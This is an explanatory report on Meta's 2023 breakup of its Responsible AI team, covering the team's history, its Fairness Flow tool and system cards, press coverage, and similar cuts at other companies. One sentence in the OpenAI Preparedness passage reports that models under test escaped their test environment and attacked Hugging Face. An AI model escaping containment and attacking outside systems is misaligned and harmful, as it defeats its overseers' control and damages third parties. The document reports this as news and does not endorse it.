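# Meta's breakup of its Responsible AI team in November 2023

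## What the Responsible AI team did before November 2023

The Responsible AI team (RAI) was a central group at Meta that studied harms from the company's AI systems and built tools to reduce them. Most of its work concerned algorithmic bias, the tendency of a system to work worse for particular groups of people or to discriminate against them. The team began in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook, and had about 25 members by the autumn of 2023. That November, Meta split it up and moved most of its members to the product organisation that builds its generative AI. Many commentators cited the decision as evidence that the industry was retreating from AI ethics and safety.

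AI ethics and AI safety overlap but have different concerns. *Whose Safety?* (2026) defines AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared word use in the two literatures and found that bias and fairness were typical subjects of ethics papers, while only safety papers used words for catastrophic risk or for backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs transparency, an ethics term, with interpretability, a safety term, because both address the difficulty of seeing how a model works. The boundary between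 the fields is partly a matter of choice, and *Whose Safety?* counts most research on social bias in language models as ethics by definition.

By these definitions, RAI was mainly an ethics team. Facebook (2021) set out five "pillars" of responsible AI and listed fairness separately from "robustness and safety". It credited RAI with work on fairness, on documentation of models and on a way to assess the impact of AI products. It described a "red team" that attacked the company's own systems to find weaknesses under robustness and safety, where it did not mention RAI.

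### From a five-person lab to Responsible AI

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, by the journalist Karen Hao (2021), is the fullest account of the team's early years. It draws on repeated interviews with the team's leader and on conversations with current and former employees, many of them anonymous. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had siphoned the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In the aftermath, Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had built some of Facebook's first systems for targeting content at users and had then spread the methods across the company. His group started in April 2018 with five people and named itself the Society and AI Lab (SAIL). In 2020 it merged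 with a team that worked on data privacy to form Responsible AI.

This history explains most of the confusion over the team's age. Writers date the team to 2018 if they count from the founding of SAIL, or to 2020 if they count from the merger. Some reports give 2019, when the lab was growing but had not yet taken its later name.

SAIL initially had a broad remit. According to Hao, one early proposal was to use software that detects opinion in text to find comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to reveal them. Members expected to begin by writing guidelines for product teams, and hoped the lab would eventually evaluate AI projects across the company and stop those that broke the guidelines. Former employees told Hao it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the lab's ideas stayed theoretical.

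At the end of August 2018, President Donald Trump and other Republicans stepped up accusations that Facebook, Twitter and Google suppressed conservative voices. Three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, held his first meeting with Quiñonero since the lab's creation. Zuckerberg wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. Bias became the lab's top priority, and the lab got more money and staff.

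Hao attributes the choice to Facebook's desire for growth and its expectation of regulation. Accusations of political bias threatened to drive away conservative users and provoke a Republican-led government into regulating the company, and work on bias gave Zuckerberg a way to respond. Schroepfer also predicted that Congress would soon pass laws against algorithmic discrimination. Work on misinformation and polarisation, however, could conflict with growth, because Facebook's ranking models promoted whatever kept people engaged, and the company wanted more engagement. Hao found that neither RAI nor any other team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit the spread of misinformation. Facebook disputed her account of its motives. A spokesperson told her that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and another said that work on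 misinformation was spread among teams with the relevant expertise.

Hao's dates and her account of the change in priorities are well supported, since they came from people inside the company. The motive is her inference, though Schroepfer's prediction about Congress gives it some support. The lab was already working on bias before the meeting with Zuckerberg, which gave that work precedence over everything else the lab might have done. Isabel Kloumann, a founding member of SAIL, presented the lab's tool for measuring bias at Facebook's developer conference on 2 May 2018, as Quartz reported at the time. That was more than four months before the meeting. Research on AI bias was also drawing wide attention outside the company that year, and Quiñonero was reading it.

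### Fairness Flow

Kloumann's tool became Fairness Flow, the team's best-known product. Facebook first tried it on an algorithm that recommended jobs. According to Quartz, the tests compared the quality of recommendations between men and women, and between people over and under 40. The company did not say whether it had found any bias.

Kloumann and her colleague Jonathan Tannen described the procedure in Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021). For each item in a data set, an engineer supplies the model's prediction, the correct label, the person's group (an age band or a gender, for example) and a weight that corrects for uneven sampling. The engineer also specifies the model type and the measurements to make. The software then divides the data by group and calculates how many examples each group has, how accurately the model classifies or ranks them, and whether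 its predictions are systematically too high or too low. It returns a report with the results, their statistical confidence and a written guide to reading them. It can also store the results so that engineers can monitor a model over time.

A second function checks the human labels from which models learn. The software compares ordinary labellers' decisions with a set of expert labels to distinguish whether a gap between groups arises because one group's content is harder to judge or because the labellers are applying a different standard to it. Whichever function finds a gap, the product team still has to find out whether it comes from too little training data, missing information or a real difference in behaviour, and then decide whether it is unfair.

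That last decision is difficult because definitions of fairness can conflict. For example, suppose a model estimates the probability that a post is harassment, and Facebook removes every post that scores above 50%. Engineers test the model on 100 posts by people in group A and 100 by people in group B. For simplicity, every post scores either 80% or 10%, and the scores are accurate for both groups.

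| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scoring 80% (removed) | 50, including 40 harassing | 10, including 8 harassing |
| Posts scoring 10% (left up) | 50, including 5 harassing | 90, including 9 harassing |
| Correct decisions | 85 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Harassing posts missed | 5 of 45 (11%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |

Overall accuracy is similar, at 85% and 89%. The model is fair in the sense that it treats posts with the same score the same way, whoever wrote them, but badly unfair if fairness means missing the same share of harassing posts in each group. Facebook could reduce the share it misses in group B to about group A's by removing 70 more of group B's posts, but 63 of those would be harmless.

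The team's preferred answer appears in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), by Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, including Quiñonero and Kloumann. *Fairness On The Ground* starts from the harm done by mistakes. Suppose missing a harassing post is *c* times as bad as removing a harmless one, and a post has probability *p* of being harassing. Leaving it up has an expected harm of *cp* and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so removal is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). This threshold does not depend on how common harassment is in a group, so if mistakes are equally harmful in both groups, both should face the same threshold.

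Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical cancer patients. They suppose that missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving needless chemotherapy, so doctors should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. In their example, this rule misses 43% of cancers in men and 22% in women, but evening out those rates would leave at least one sex worse off and neither better off. The argument assumes that each kind of mistake is equally harmful for men and women. If the cancer were deadlier in women, their threshold should be lower. The argument is also harder to apply when the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. In spam filtering, for example, wrongful removals hurt publishers and missed spam hurts readers. Bakalar and colleagues leave it to the people who design products and write policy to decide whose losses count for more.

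At Facebook, the choice of fairness definition could decide whether a model went into use, and RAI had no power to enforce its choice. Fairness Flow came with four definitions of fairness and guidance on choosing among them. Hao reported that, in a case study on misinformation, RAI advised that if conservatives posted a larger share of the misinformation, a fair model should flag a larger share of conservative content, and likewise for liberals. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that the team once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such behaviour and declined to comment on the record about the retraining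 of misinformation models. Many of the disputes Hao describes predate the adoption of Fairness Flow, so they do not show RAI losing an argument over its own tool.

RAI also could not make anyone run the test. In 2021 Facebook did not require the teams behind the news feed, advertising or other products to use Fairness Flow, and Hao noted that it still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth. Facebook described use of the tool as "currently optional" and said it aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments over time. Two outside researchers criticised the tool. Os Keyes of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that it was "a very standard process" and objected that it measured accuracy against a single version of the truth, even though labellers in Dubai and Germany might reasonably disagree. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London argued that treating differences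 already in the data as acceptable could allow prejudice, as long as the prejudice was systematic enough.

### System cards

The team's other main public product was the system card, a document that explains to users how an AI system such as a feed-ranking system works. (Other AI developers use the same name for the safety reports they publish with new models.) Technology companies already published model cards, each describing a single model. RAI wanted something broader because a product usually combines several models, and one model can do different jobs in different products. For instance, a model that recognises what is in a photograph might help remove harmful images in one system and recommend posts in another. Meta published the first card, a pilot covering Instagram's feed ranking, in February 2022 with *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022).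 Meta acknowledged in it that its systems change too often for any card to be definitive, and that too much detail could help people attack the systems.

In June 2023 Meta published 22 system cards, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram. Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) lists four parts in each card: an overview, the steps by which the system chooses content, instructions for changing what one sees, and a description of the most important prediction models. Meta limited the last part to ten models per system because its research suggested that too much technical detail made the cards less clear. None of the four parts covers how well a system works for different groups of people, so the cards did not give users the results of any fairness tests.

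### Reorganisation and decline

Quiñonero left in 2021. On 2 June 2022 Meta (2022) announced that it was breaking up its central AI organisation and giving ownership of AI systems to its product groups, because the central structure had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI, had drawn up the plan and left the company that month. The teams that worked on recommendations and advertising moved into product engineering, while RAI moved to a group called Social Impact. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Social Impact as a group that made tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms.

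That was an odd place to move specialists if the aim was to bring them closer to the models they examined, which is how Meta presented the change. In March 2023 Meta told Tristan Bove, for *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023), that it had decentralised RAI the year before and that the team's staff now worked more closely with product design groups. Esteban Arcaute, then RAI's director, said that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". Bove also distinguished RAI from the Responsible Innovation team, which Meta had disbanded in September 2022.

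Staff cuts followed the move to Social Impact. Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce, in November 2022, but published accounts do not show how many were RAI members. The best figures for the team's size come from an October 2023 Business Insider report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*: 30 people in 2020, nearly 40 at its peak and an estimated 25 at the time of the report. These numbers are second-hand, and Benzinga produced its summary partly with AI tools, although its editors reviewed it. According to another summary, the headcount halved, but a fall from nearly 40 to 25 is a loss of only a little over a third.

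The same report described a change in the team's purpose, which one insider summed up as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti said the team turned towards legal compliance in 2022, under Arcaute, and called the change "reasonable", but acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it. Meta's review of the previous year's responsible AI work (Meta, 2023) prominently featured a system for distributing housing advertisements more evenly, which the company had designed as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. If Hao was right about 2018, regulation had shaped the team's work almost from the start, and the later change was smaller than it seemed to some of the staff. Benzinga noted that the team still published more than 20 system cards, though some insiders thought the cards had taken too long.

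## What was reported and what Meta confirmed

On Saturday 18 November 2023, a month after Business Insider described the team's decline, The Information reported that Meta was splitting it up. The Information, a subscription technology news site, cited an internal Meta post it had seen. According to The Decoder's short summary of the story, *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, most of RAI's staff would join the Generative AI group and the rest would join the unit responsible for AI infrastructure, the systems on which Meta trains and runs its models.

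Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said that "these changes will allow us to better scale to meet our future needs" and that Meta would keep investing in safe and responsible AI. An unnamed spokesperson gave Reuters the same assurances by email and said the changes were meant to bring the staff closer to the development of Meta's core products and technologies.

Meta confirmed that it was moving team members to its Generative AI group and to AI infrastructure. According to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023), Meta said that the people going to the Generative AI group would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". It did not say which efforts were relevant or how much of anyone's time they would take. The statement, as quoted by Reuters, did not cover the people going to AI infrastructure.

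The word "scale" was even vaguer. Meta may have meant that specialists would reach more products if they worked inside product teams, or only that its AI development was about to grow. The company gave no figures that could be used later to check whether the change had worked.

### How the wording changed

Reuters published two versions of the story that Saturday. In the first, Gursimran Kaur wrote that Meta was "breaking up" a team that "worked on" understanding and preventing harms from AI, and that the company was diverting more resources to generative AI. Kaur attributed the news to The Information and noted that Meta had not immediately replied. By 5:15 p.m., according to the timestamp on Investing.com's copy, Reuters had received Meta's statement and rewritten the story to say that Meta was "dispersing" the members among other groups, "where they will continue to work on preventing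 harms".

Both versions gave nearly the same account of who was going where. The first left open whether the work would continue, while the second, citing Meta, reported that it would. Reuters also replaced the clause about diverting resources with Meta's own reason. The new opening was more definite than the words Reuters quoted further down, since supporting "relevant" efforts could be a small part of a job.

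The Verge's *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team* (2023) took Carvill's remarks from The Information and noted that Meta had not answered its own request for comment. It also listed failures of Meta's automated systems, including a mistranslation that led to a false arrest and biased images in WhatsApp's AI stickers. It did not report that RAI had reviewed any of those systems, so the list is poor evidence of what the team had been preventing.

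CNBC gave the strongest description of the team's powers. Its story, which survives in a Newsio repost titled *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*, called RAI "the team dedicated to regulating the safety" of Meta's AI ventures during development and deployment. CNBC attributed the whole sentence to a Meta spokesperson, so it is unclear whether the description came from Meta or CNBC.

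Either way, CNBC's description was wrong, though it was close to what the founding members had hoped for in 2018. A regulator sets rules that others must follow and can act when they break them. RAI supplied tools and advice, mostly about fairness, and product teams could decline to use its main test. It came closest to setting rules with a framework for rating how thoroughly a product team dealt with fairness. Facebook wrote in 2021 that the product teams in its central AI organisation were beginning to include the framework in their goals, and that it hoped eventually to require similar goals across the company. Meta broke up that organisation in June 2022. In October 2023, according to The Verge's summary, Business Insider still found that RAI had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other parts of the company before carrying out its plans.

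The phrase still spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reproduced a 19 November social media post saying the division had "regulated the safety" of Meta's AI. The mistake matters because losing a regulator would be much more serious than losing a small advisory team.

Mashable's *Meta shutters its Responsible AI team* (2023) described reassignments, though its headline suggested a closure. It also put quotation marks around Reuters' paraphrase of Meta's reason, as though the spokesperson had used those words. Reuters, CNBC, The Verge and Mashable all relied on The Information's story, Meta's statement or both, and none quoted a team member about the move, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

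### Four separate claims

The reports support only the claim that RAI ceased to exist. From the headlines, a reader could also conclude that Meta dismissed the team's members, that their work ended, or that Meta had no safety staff left.

The claim that Meta disbanded the team is well supported. Meta preferred to talk about where the members were going, but CNBC attributed its report of the disbanding to a Meta spokesperson, and Meta said in an emailed statement that the members would move to two other organisations. No outlet reported that a smaller RAI would continue. "Disbanded", "broken up" and "dispersed" are all fair descriptions, although "dispersed" makes it clearer that the people stayed at the company.

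There is no evidence that Meta dismissed the members in November 2023; the layoffs came earlier. The Verge, citing Business Insider, placed them in a restructuring "earlier this year" that had left RAI "a shell of a team". TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* described the November change as a restructuring of "what remains" of a team that had already lost members to layoffs in 2023. Benzinga, also summarising Business Insider, put the staff reductions after the team's move to Social Impact but gave no date, so some of the cuts may date from late 2022. A few people might have resigned or turned down a new post, since Meta did not account for every member by name.

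The reports do not show that the Responsible AI work had stopped in November 2023, but they offer only weak evidence that it would continue as before. Meta said that it would continue, and nobody reported otherwise at the time, but the only evidence was the company's word. Specialists can keep their jobs but lose the time or authority to do the same work. Meta's published remarks also did not mention Fairness Flow or the system cards, so they did not commit the company to maintaining either.

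By Meta's account of the reassignments, it still had safety staff after the breakup. RAI had also not been the company's only group concerned with harm. Zvika Krieger, who had led the Responsible Innovation team, told Fortune (2022) that Meta still had thousands of employees working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation. Krieger said this a year before the breakup, in the month of Meta's mass layoffs, so it can't be used as a headcount for November 2023. Most of those employees would also have been protecting users of social networks, which is a different job from testing AI models.

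*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides better evidence about AI models. It compared companies' promises with what they had made public, and found that Meta supported teams building safety tools, such as Llama Guard 3, for AI developers. But it marked Meta down on a promise to empower its trust and safety team, which monitors risks such as bias and misinformation, because it found no relevant evidence that Meta had done so.

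### Confusion with other teams

Some accounts of the breakup confuse RAI with the Responsible Innovation team, which Meta had disbanded 14 months earlier. Margaret Stewart, the Facebook vice president who helped found that team, compared it to a family doctor in a company article, *Breadth & depth* (Stewart, 2021). Product teams came to it early in a design, through office hours or a workshop, and it helped them imagine how a product might hurt people, including through deliberate misuse. It then referred them to specialists where necessary. Stewart's examples of specialists included teams working on privacy, safety and "responsible uses of AI", so RAI was the kind of group to which Responsible Innovation referred product teams.

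| | Responsible Innovation team | Responsible AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Possible harms from any new product | Harms from AI systems, chiefly bias |
| Began | 2018 | 2018, as the Society and AI Lab |
| Size near the end | About two dozen | About 25 |
| Disbanded | September 2022 | November 2023 |
| What Meta said about the staff | Most would continue similar work, but new jobs were not guaranteed | Most would join the Generative AI group and some AI infrastructure |

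The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the 2022 closure. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) described it as a cost-cutting measure at a time when Meta's revenue was falling. Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield instead told the Journal that the money and staff would do more good in "more issue-specific teams", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. Six months later, according to Bove, Meta said that most former members were still at the company and working directly with product teams.

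The two teams were easy to confuse because they had similar names and sizes, and news reports often mentioned them together. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* (2022) covered the end of Responsible Innovation and added that Meta had moved RAI into Social Impact that summer. Startup Daily's *Not responsible*, which covered the breakup of RAI, opened with Meta's closure of its "responsible innovation branch" a year before. Both outlets distinguished between the teams. Readers who confuse them are most likely to misapply Meta's 2022 warning that staff might not get new jobs, which does not appear in the reports of November 2023.

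Meta also gave similar explanations in 2022 and 2023. In a 2022 statement quoted in CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, Porterfield said Meta was "scaling" the work by placing experts in important product areas. Porterfield made the claim more specific by adding that more people were doing such work inside product teams than two years earlier. Carvill's 2023 statement made no such comparison. The appeal to "issue-specific teams" also fits poorly with Meta's later decision to break up RAI, which was an issue-specific team.

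Meta did dismiss a group of AI safety specialists in 2026. This could be confused with the breakup of RAI, but those specialists had joined Meta two and a half years after RAI ended. In June 2026 Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. It let them go about three months later, according to 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, for the Korean news site iNews24. Gold (2026) had broken the story for Semafor in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed a clash of working styles and said that the company's superintelligence laboratory was still working on safety and alignment.

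### What Meta left unpublished

Neither Meta nor The Information published the full internal post. Its author, exact wording and any reasons it gave employees are unknown outside the company, apart from what The Information reported. The public therefore cannot compare what Meta told its staff with what it told reporters.

Meta did not say how many people it moved. If Business Insider's October estimate of 25 still held, "most" could mean anywhere from 13 to 24 people. The difference matters because a dozen people in AI infrastructure could form their own working group, while one or two probably could not.

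Meta did not say whether the former RAI members would stay together inside the Generative AI group or join separate product teams, or whether their new managers would judge them on reducing harm or on shipping products. It named nobody to take over Fairness Flow, the system cards or RAI's advice to teams outside generative AI, such as feed ranking and advertising. It also did not say whether anyone would still be responsible for looking for bias across the whole company.

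## Retreat, reorganisation or little change: three readings of the move

Meta disclosed so little about the new arrangement that outsiders had to interpret the breakup from its context. Some thought Meta was retreating from AI ethics as it raced to release generative AI. Meta said the reorganisation would bring specialists closer to the products they worked on, and some industry analysts found that plausible. Earlier reporting on RAI supports a third reading, that the team was already too weak for its breakup to change much.

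### Retreat from AI ethics

Esther Ajao wrote in TechTarget that Meta had "moved in the opposite direction" as pressure for AI regulation grew. Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the analyst firm Deep Analysis told her that companies would keep putting profit first unless someone firmly enforced rules on AI. He thought making AI truly safe took more time and money than made business sense, though he did not think technology companies wanted to release harmful AI.

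Meta was one of several companies to cut or break up such a team within about a year. Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. The team had expected this and hurried to publish months of research before he took over, according to Bove's summary of reporting by Wired. In March 2023 Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service. The evidence for Google is weaker. The Financial Times reported the same month that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs, but a Google spokesperson called the claims "inaccurate" and said the company was still investing in those teams.

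The evidence from Microsoft is much better. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported in March 2023 that Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They showed product teams how to apply Microsoft's AI principles. In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. It eliminated the team on 6 March 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs.

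Platformer obtained audio of a meeting after the October reorganisation in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft corporate vice president, attributed the change to pressure from the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. He said the pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also told the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving", and said more of the work would happen inside product teams, but Microsoft closed the team five months later.

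Meta's explanation in November 2023 was close to Montgomery's, which is a good reason to be wary of it. But the recording is evidence of Microsoft's motives, and no comparable recording from Meta has become public. Microsoft also laid off the last members of its team, while Meta said it was giving RAI's members new posts. Microsoft had other teams besides ethics and society. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and Platformer counted three groups still working on the risks of AI. Microsoft told Bove that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics. Former members of the closed team replied that rules were not enough, because designers who read the office's principles often could not see how they applied to their own product.

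The cuts also came during general layoffs. By Bove's count, technology companies had shed more than 300,000 jobs since the start of 2022. Meta cut 13% of its workforce in November 2022 and was planning further rounds that could match it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Platformer listed in March 2023. Two such cuts would remove about a quarter of a company's staff. RAI shrank by a little over a third, from nearly 40 people to about 25, so it lost perhaps four more people than it would have from two cuts at the company-wide rate. That is too few to show that Meta singled the team out. But general layoffs cannot explain the breakup itself, because Meta kept the staff when it disbanded the team.

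Meta gave up a group that had some distance from product goals. In 2022 it had moved RAI to Social Impact, which had no generative AI product to launch. A specialist there could advise a product team to delay a release without answering to the manager who wanted it. Platformer noted that teams like this have to say "no" or "slow down" in organisations that often don't want to hear it. After the move, most of RAI's members worked for the organisation whose products they might want to delay.

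Other companies have since broken up similar teams. In January 2024 Google restructured its Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles, and the team lost its leader, Jen Gennai. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which relays a Wired story, quotes Google as saying the work would continue in a stronger form, though the company gave no details. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, in the same division. Google's change therefore differed from Meta's, because most of the staff stayed outside the product teams.

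OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026 and transferred its seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February. OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, and said its members would do similar work elsewhere. Despite its name, the team did not work on making models safe, so OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its superalignment team, which studied long-term existential threats from AI, is better evidence of a retreat from safety.

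A larger dispute followed that summer, when the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Weeks earlier, models under test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget corrected its own story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), explaining that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the founder of RAI, had once led Preparedness. He stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

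Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agreed that senior staff in different areas were each responsible for one kind of risk, such as biological or cyber risk. They disagreed about whether that still amounted to a team. There was no such dispute at Meta, which acknowledged that RAI was gone.

### Moving specialists closer to the product

The argument for embedding specialists is that many harms are easiest to prevent early. If a team plans to train an image generator on photographs in which nearly all the doctors are men, a specialist who sees the data beforehand can ask for a better collection. Once the model is finished, the specialist can only recommend filters, retraining or a delay. Embedded staff are more likely to be involved from the start, and they learn how the product works.

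Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget there was "some logic to shifting the AI ethics team closer to the engineering teams", since each could learn about the other's goals, methods and constraints. But he advises his clients to take a hybrid approach, in which ethics specialists work with engineers during development and a separate layer oversees risk, legal questions and compliance. That layer matters because embedded staff report to the product's managers, who may not welcome a warning that delays a launch. Meta's statement covered moving staff closer to engineers but did not mention a separate oversight layer.

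Other analysts suggested business reasons. Nikhil Lai of Forrester linked the breakup to Meta's "year of efficiency" and a renewed focus on core products. Michael Bennett, responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, thought Meta might want the team to contribute more to revenue, or might be spreading its members around to continue the work elsewhere. He also suggested that Meta expected new regulation within six to 12 months, which would make legal compliance more pressing than advice from an internal ethics team. These motives are plausible, but the analysts were reasoning from outside the company, and neither efficiency nor revenue is a reason to expect less harmful products. Only Kompella gave a reason why embedding might improve the work.

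OpenAI has since used the same argument as Meta. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the 2026 restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A month earlier, OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

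Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former technology chief, made the case for a central team when Hao asked why he had created RAI instead of telling existing teams to deal with the problem. He called it "best practice". When an area is important, urgent and poorly defined, he said, the company creates a dedicated team under the right leader. Product teams take on more of the work as the area matures, but he thought a central team was "still needed" to keep up with the latest research.

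By that reasoning, Meta could have handed much of RAI's older work on ranking and advertising to product teams by 2023, while keeping a smaller central team to follow the research. Generative AI was important, urgent and poorly defined, so it called for a dedicated team. Meta could reply that the Generative AI group was the best place for such a team, and that specialists there would keep up with research at least as well. That would answer Schroepfer's stated reason, but not the separate worry that once every team looks after its own product, nobody looks for problems that fall between them.

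Facebook had already faced that difficulty with misinformation. Quiñonero told Hao that other teams were responsible for changing the ranking models to reduce it, but no other team had that job. Constantin raised a similar concern about OpenAI in 2026, writing that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

### A team too weak to miss

The case for little change comes mainly from Hao, who was writing more than two years before the breakup. She called RAI's work "essentially irrelevant" to the bigger problems of misinformation, extremism and political polarisation. Rumman Chowdhury, whose start-up advised companies on responsible AI, read the team's account of its work and found it "so oddly removed from Facebook as a product". Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies' effects on human rights, asked whether recommending extremist groups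 would count as fair if everyone got the recommendation. RAI's approach was limited in this way because a test that compares groups of people can find that a system treats them equally even if it harms them all.

RAI also had little power over the problems it did study. Product teams could skip its main test in 2021, and two years later insiders told Business Insider that it still had little autonomy. If few people had to listen to RAI, its breakup may have harmed users very little.

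Microsoft's ethics and society team also had trouble getting its recommendations adopted. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Platformer reported that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace to sell the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. If both accounts are true, the team did not get the solutions it wanted, but its warning still had some effect.

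The best reply to the claim that RAI's breakup hardly mattered is that a team without a veto can still find problems and persuade people to fix them. Hao's criticism was mostly about misinformation, and she left open whether RAI did useful work on bias. RAI's weakness might also have been an early stage of a retreat. After Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team to about seven people, the remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans.

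### Evidence from research

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied how people in these jobs get things done. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, including four who worked on machine learning without an ethics role. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

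Most of the ethics workers found their colleagues friendly but had no authority to make them act, so they relied on persuasion. Product managers controlled the time and money, and resisted advice that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for improving measures such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. When one specialist introduced engineers to tools for testing fairness, they asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, a question that often had no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on.

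Some of these findings support Meta's argument. Interviewees said their advice worked better when they gave it early in a product's design, but teams often came to them after training a model, when changes were hard to make before the deadline. Moving specialists into product teams might solve that. It would not remove the deadlines or the pressure to improve revenue and user numbers, and it could make both worse for specialists whose promotions then depended on the same targets. Ali and colleagues did not compare embedded specialists with central teams, so their interviews do not show which effect is larger.

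They also found signs that ethics teams had little reach. They contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. A director they interviewed had never consulted his company's fairness team and said it was "not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products". Six replies from personal contacts are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the view that closing many such teams would make little difference.

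A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They mostly liked the system. Compulsory review may therefore matter more than which team the specialists work in, though Ali and colleagues did not test this either.

None of this is direct evidence about RAI. Ali and colleagues published in June 2023, five months before the breakup, and disguised the companies, so readers cannot tell whether any interviewee worked at Meta.

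In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to see whether competition weakens ethical oversight. By "ethics suppression" he means that a company keeps its formal oversight but the oversight loses its influence over decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language or structures mainly for show. Frimpong read public documents, including company policies, journalism and academic work, and coded them for ethics structures, the authority of those structures, competitive pressure, staff's ability to raise concerns, and the outcome. He concluded that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited power over important decisions, and that oversight at Meta tended to react to problems after release when it could have intervened during development.

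Frimpong's design is too weak to show that competition was the cause. He chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been through public controversies over ethics, so he had no companies under less pressure to compare them with. He acknowledges that he coded the documents alone and interviewed nobody. He also wrote that evidence of conflict was "less visible" at Microsoft, but he did not discuss the ethics and society team or the recording of Montgomery, which is some of the clearest evidence about any of the four companies.

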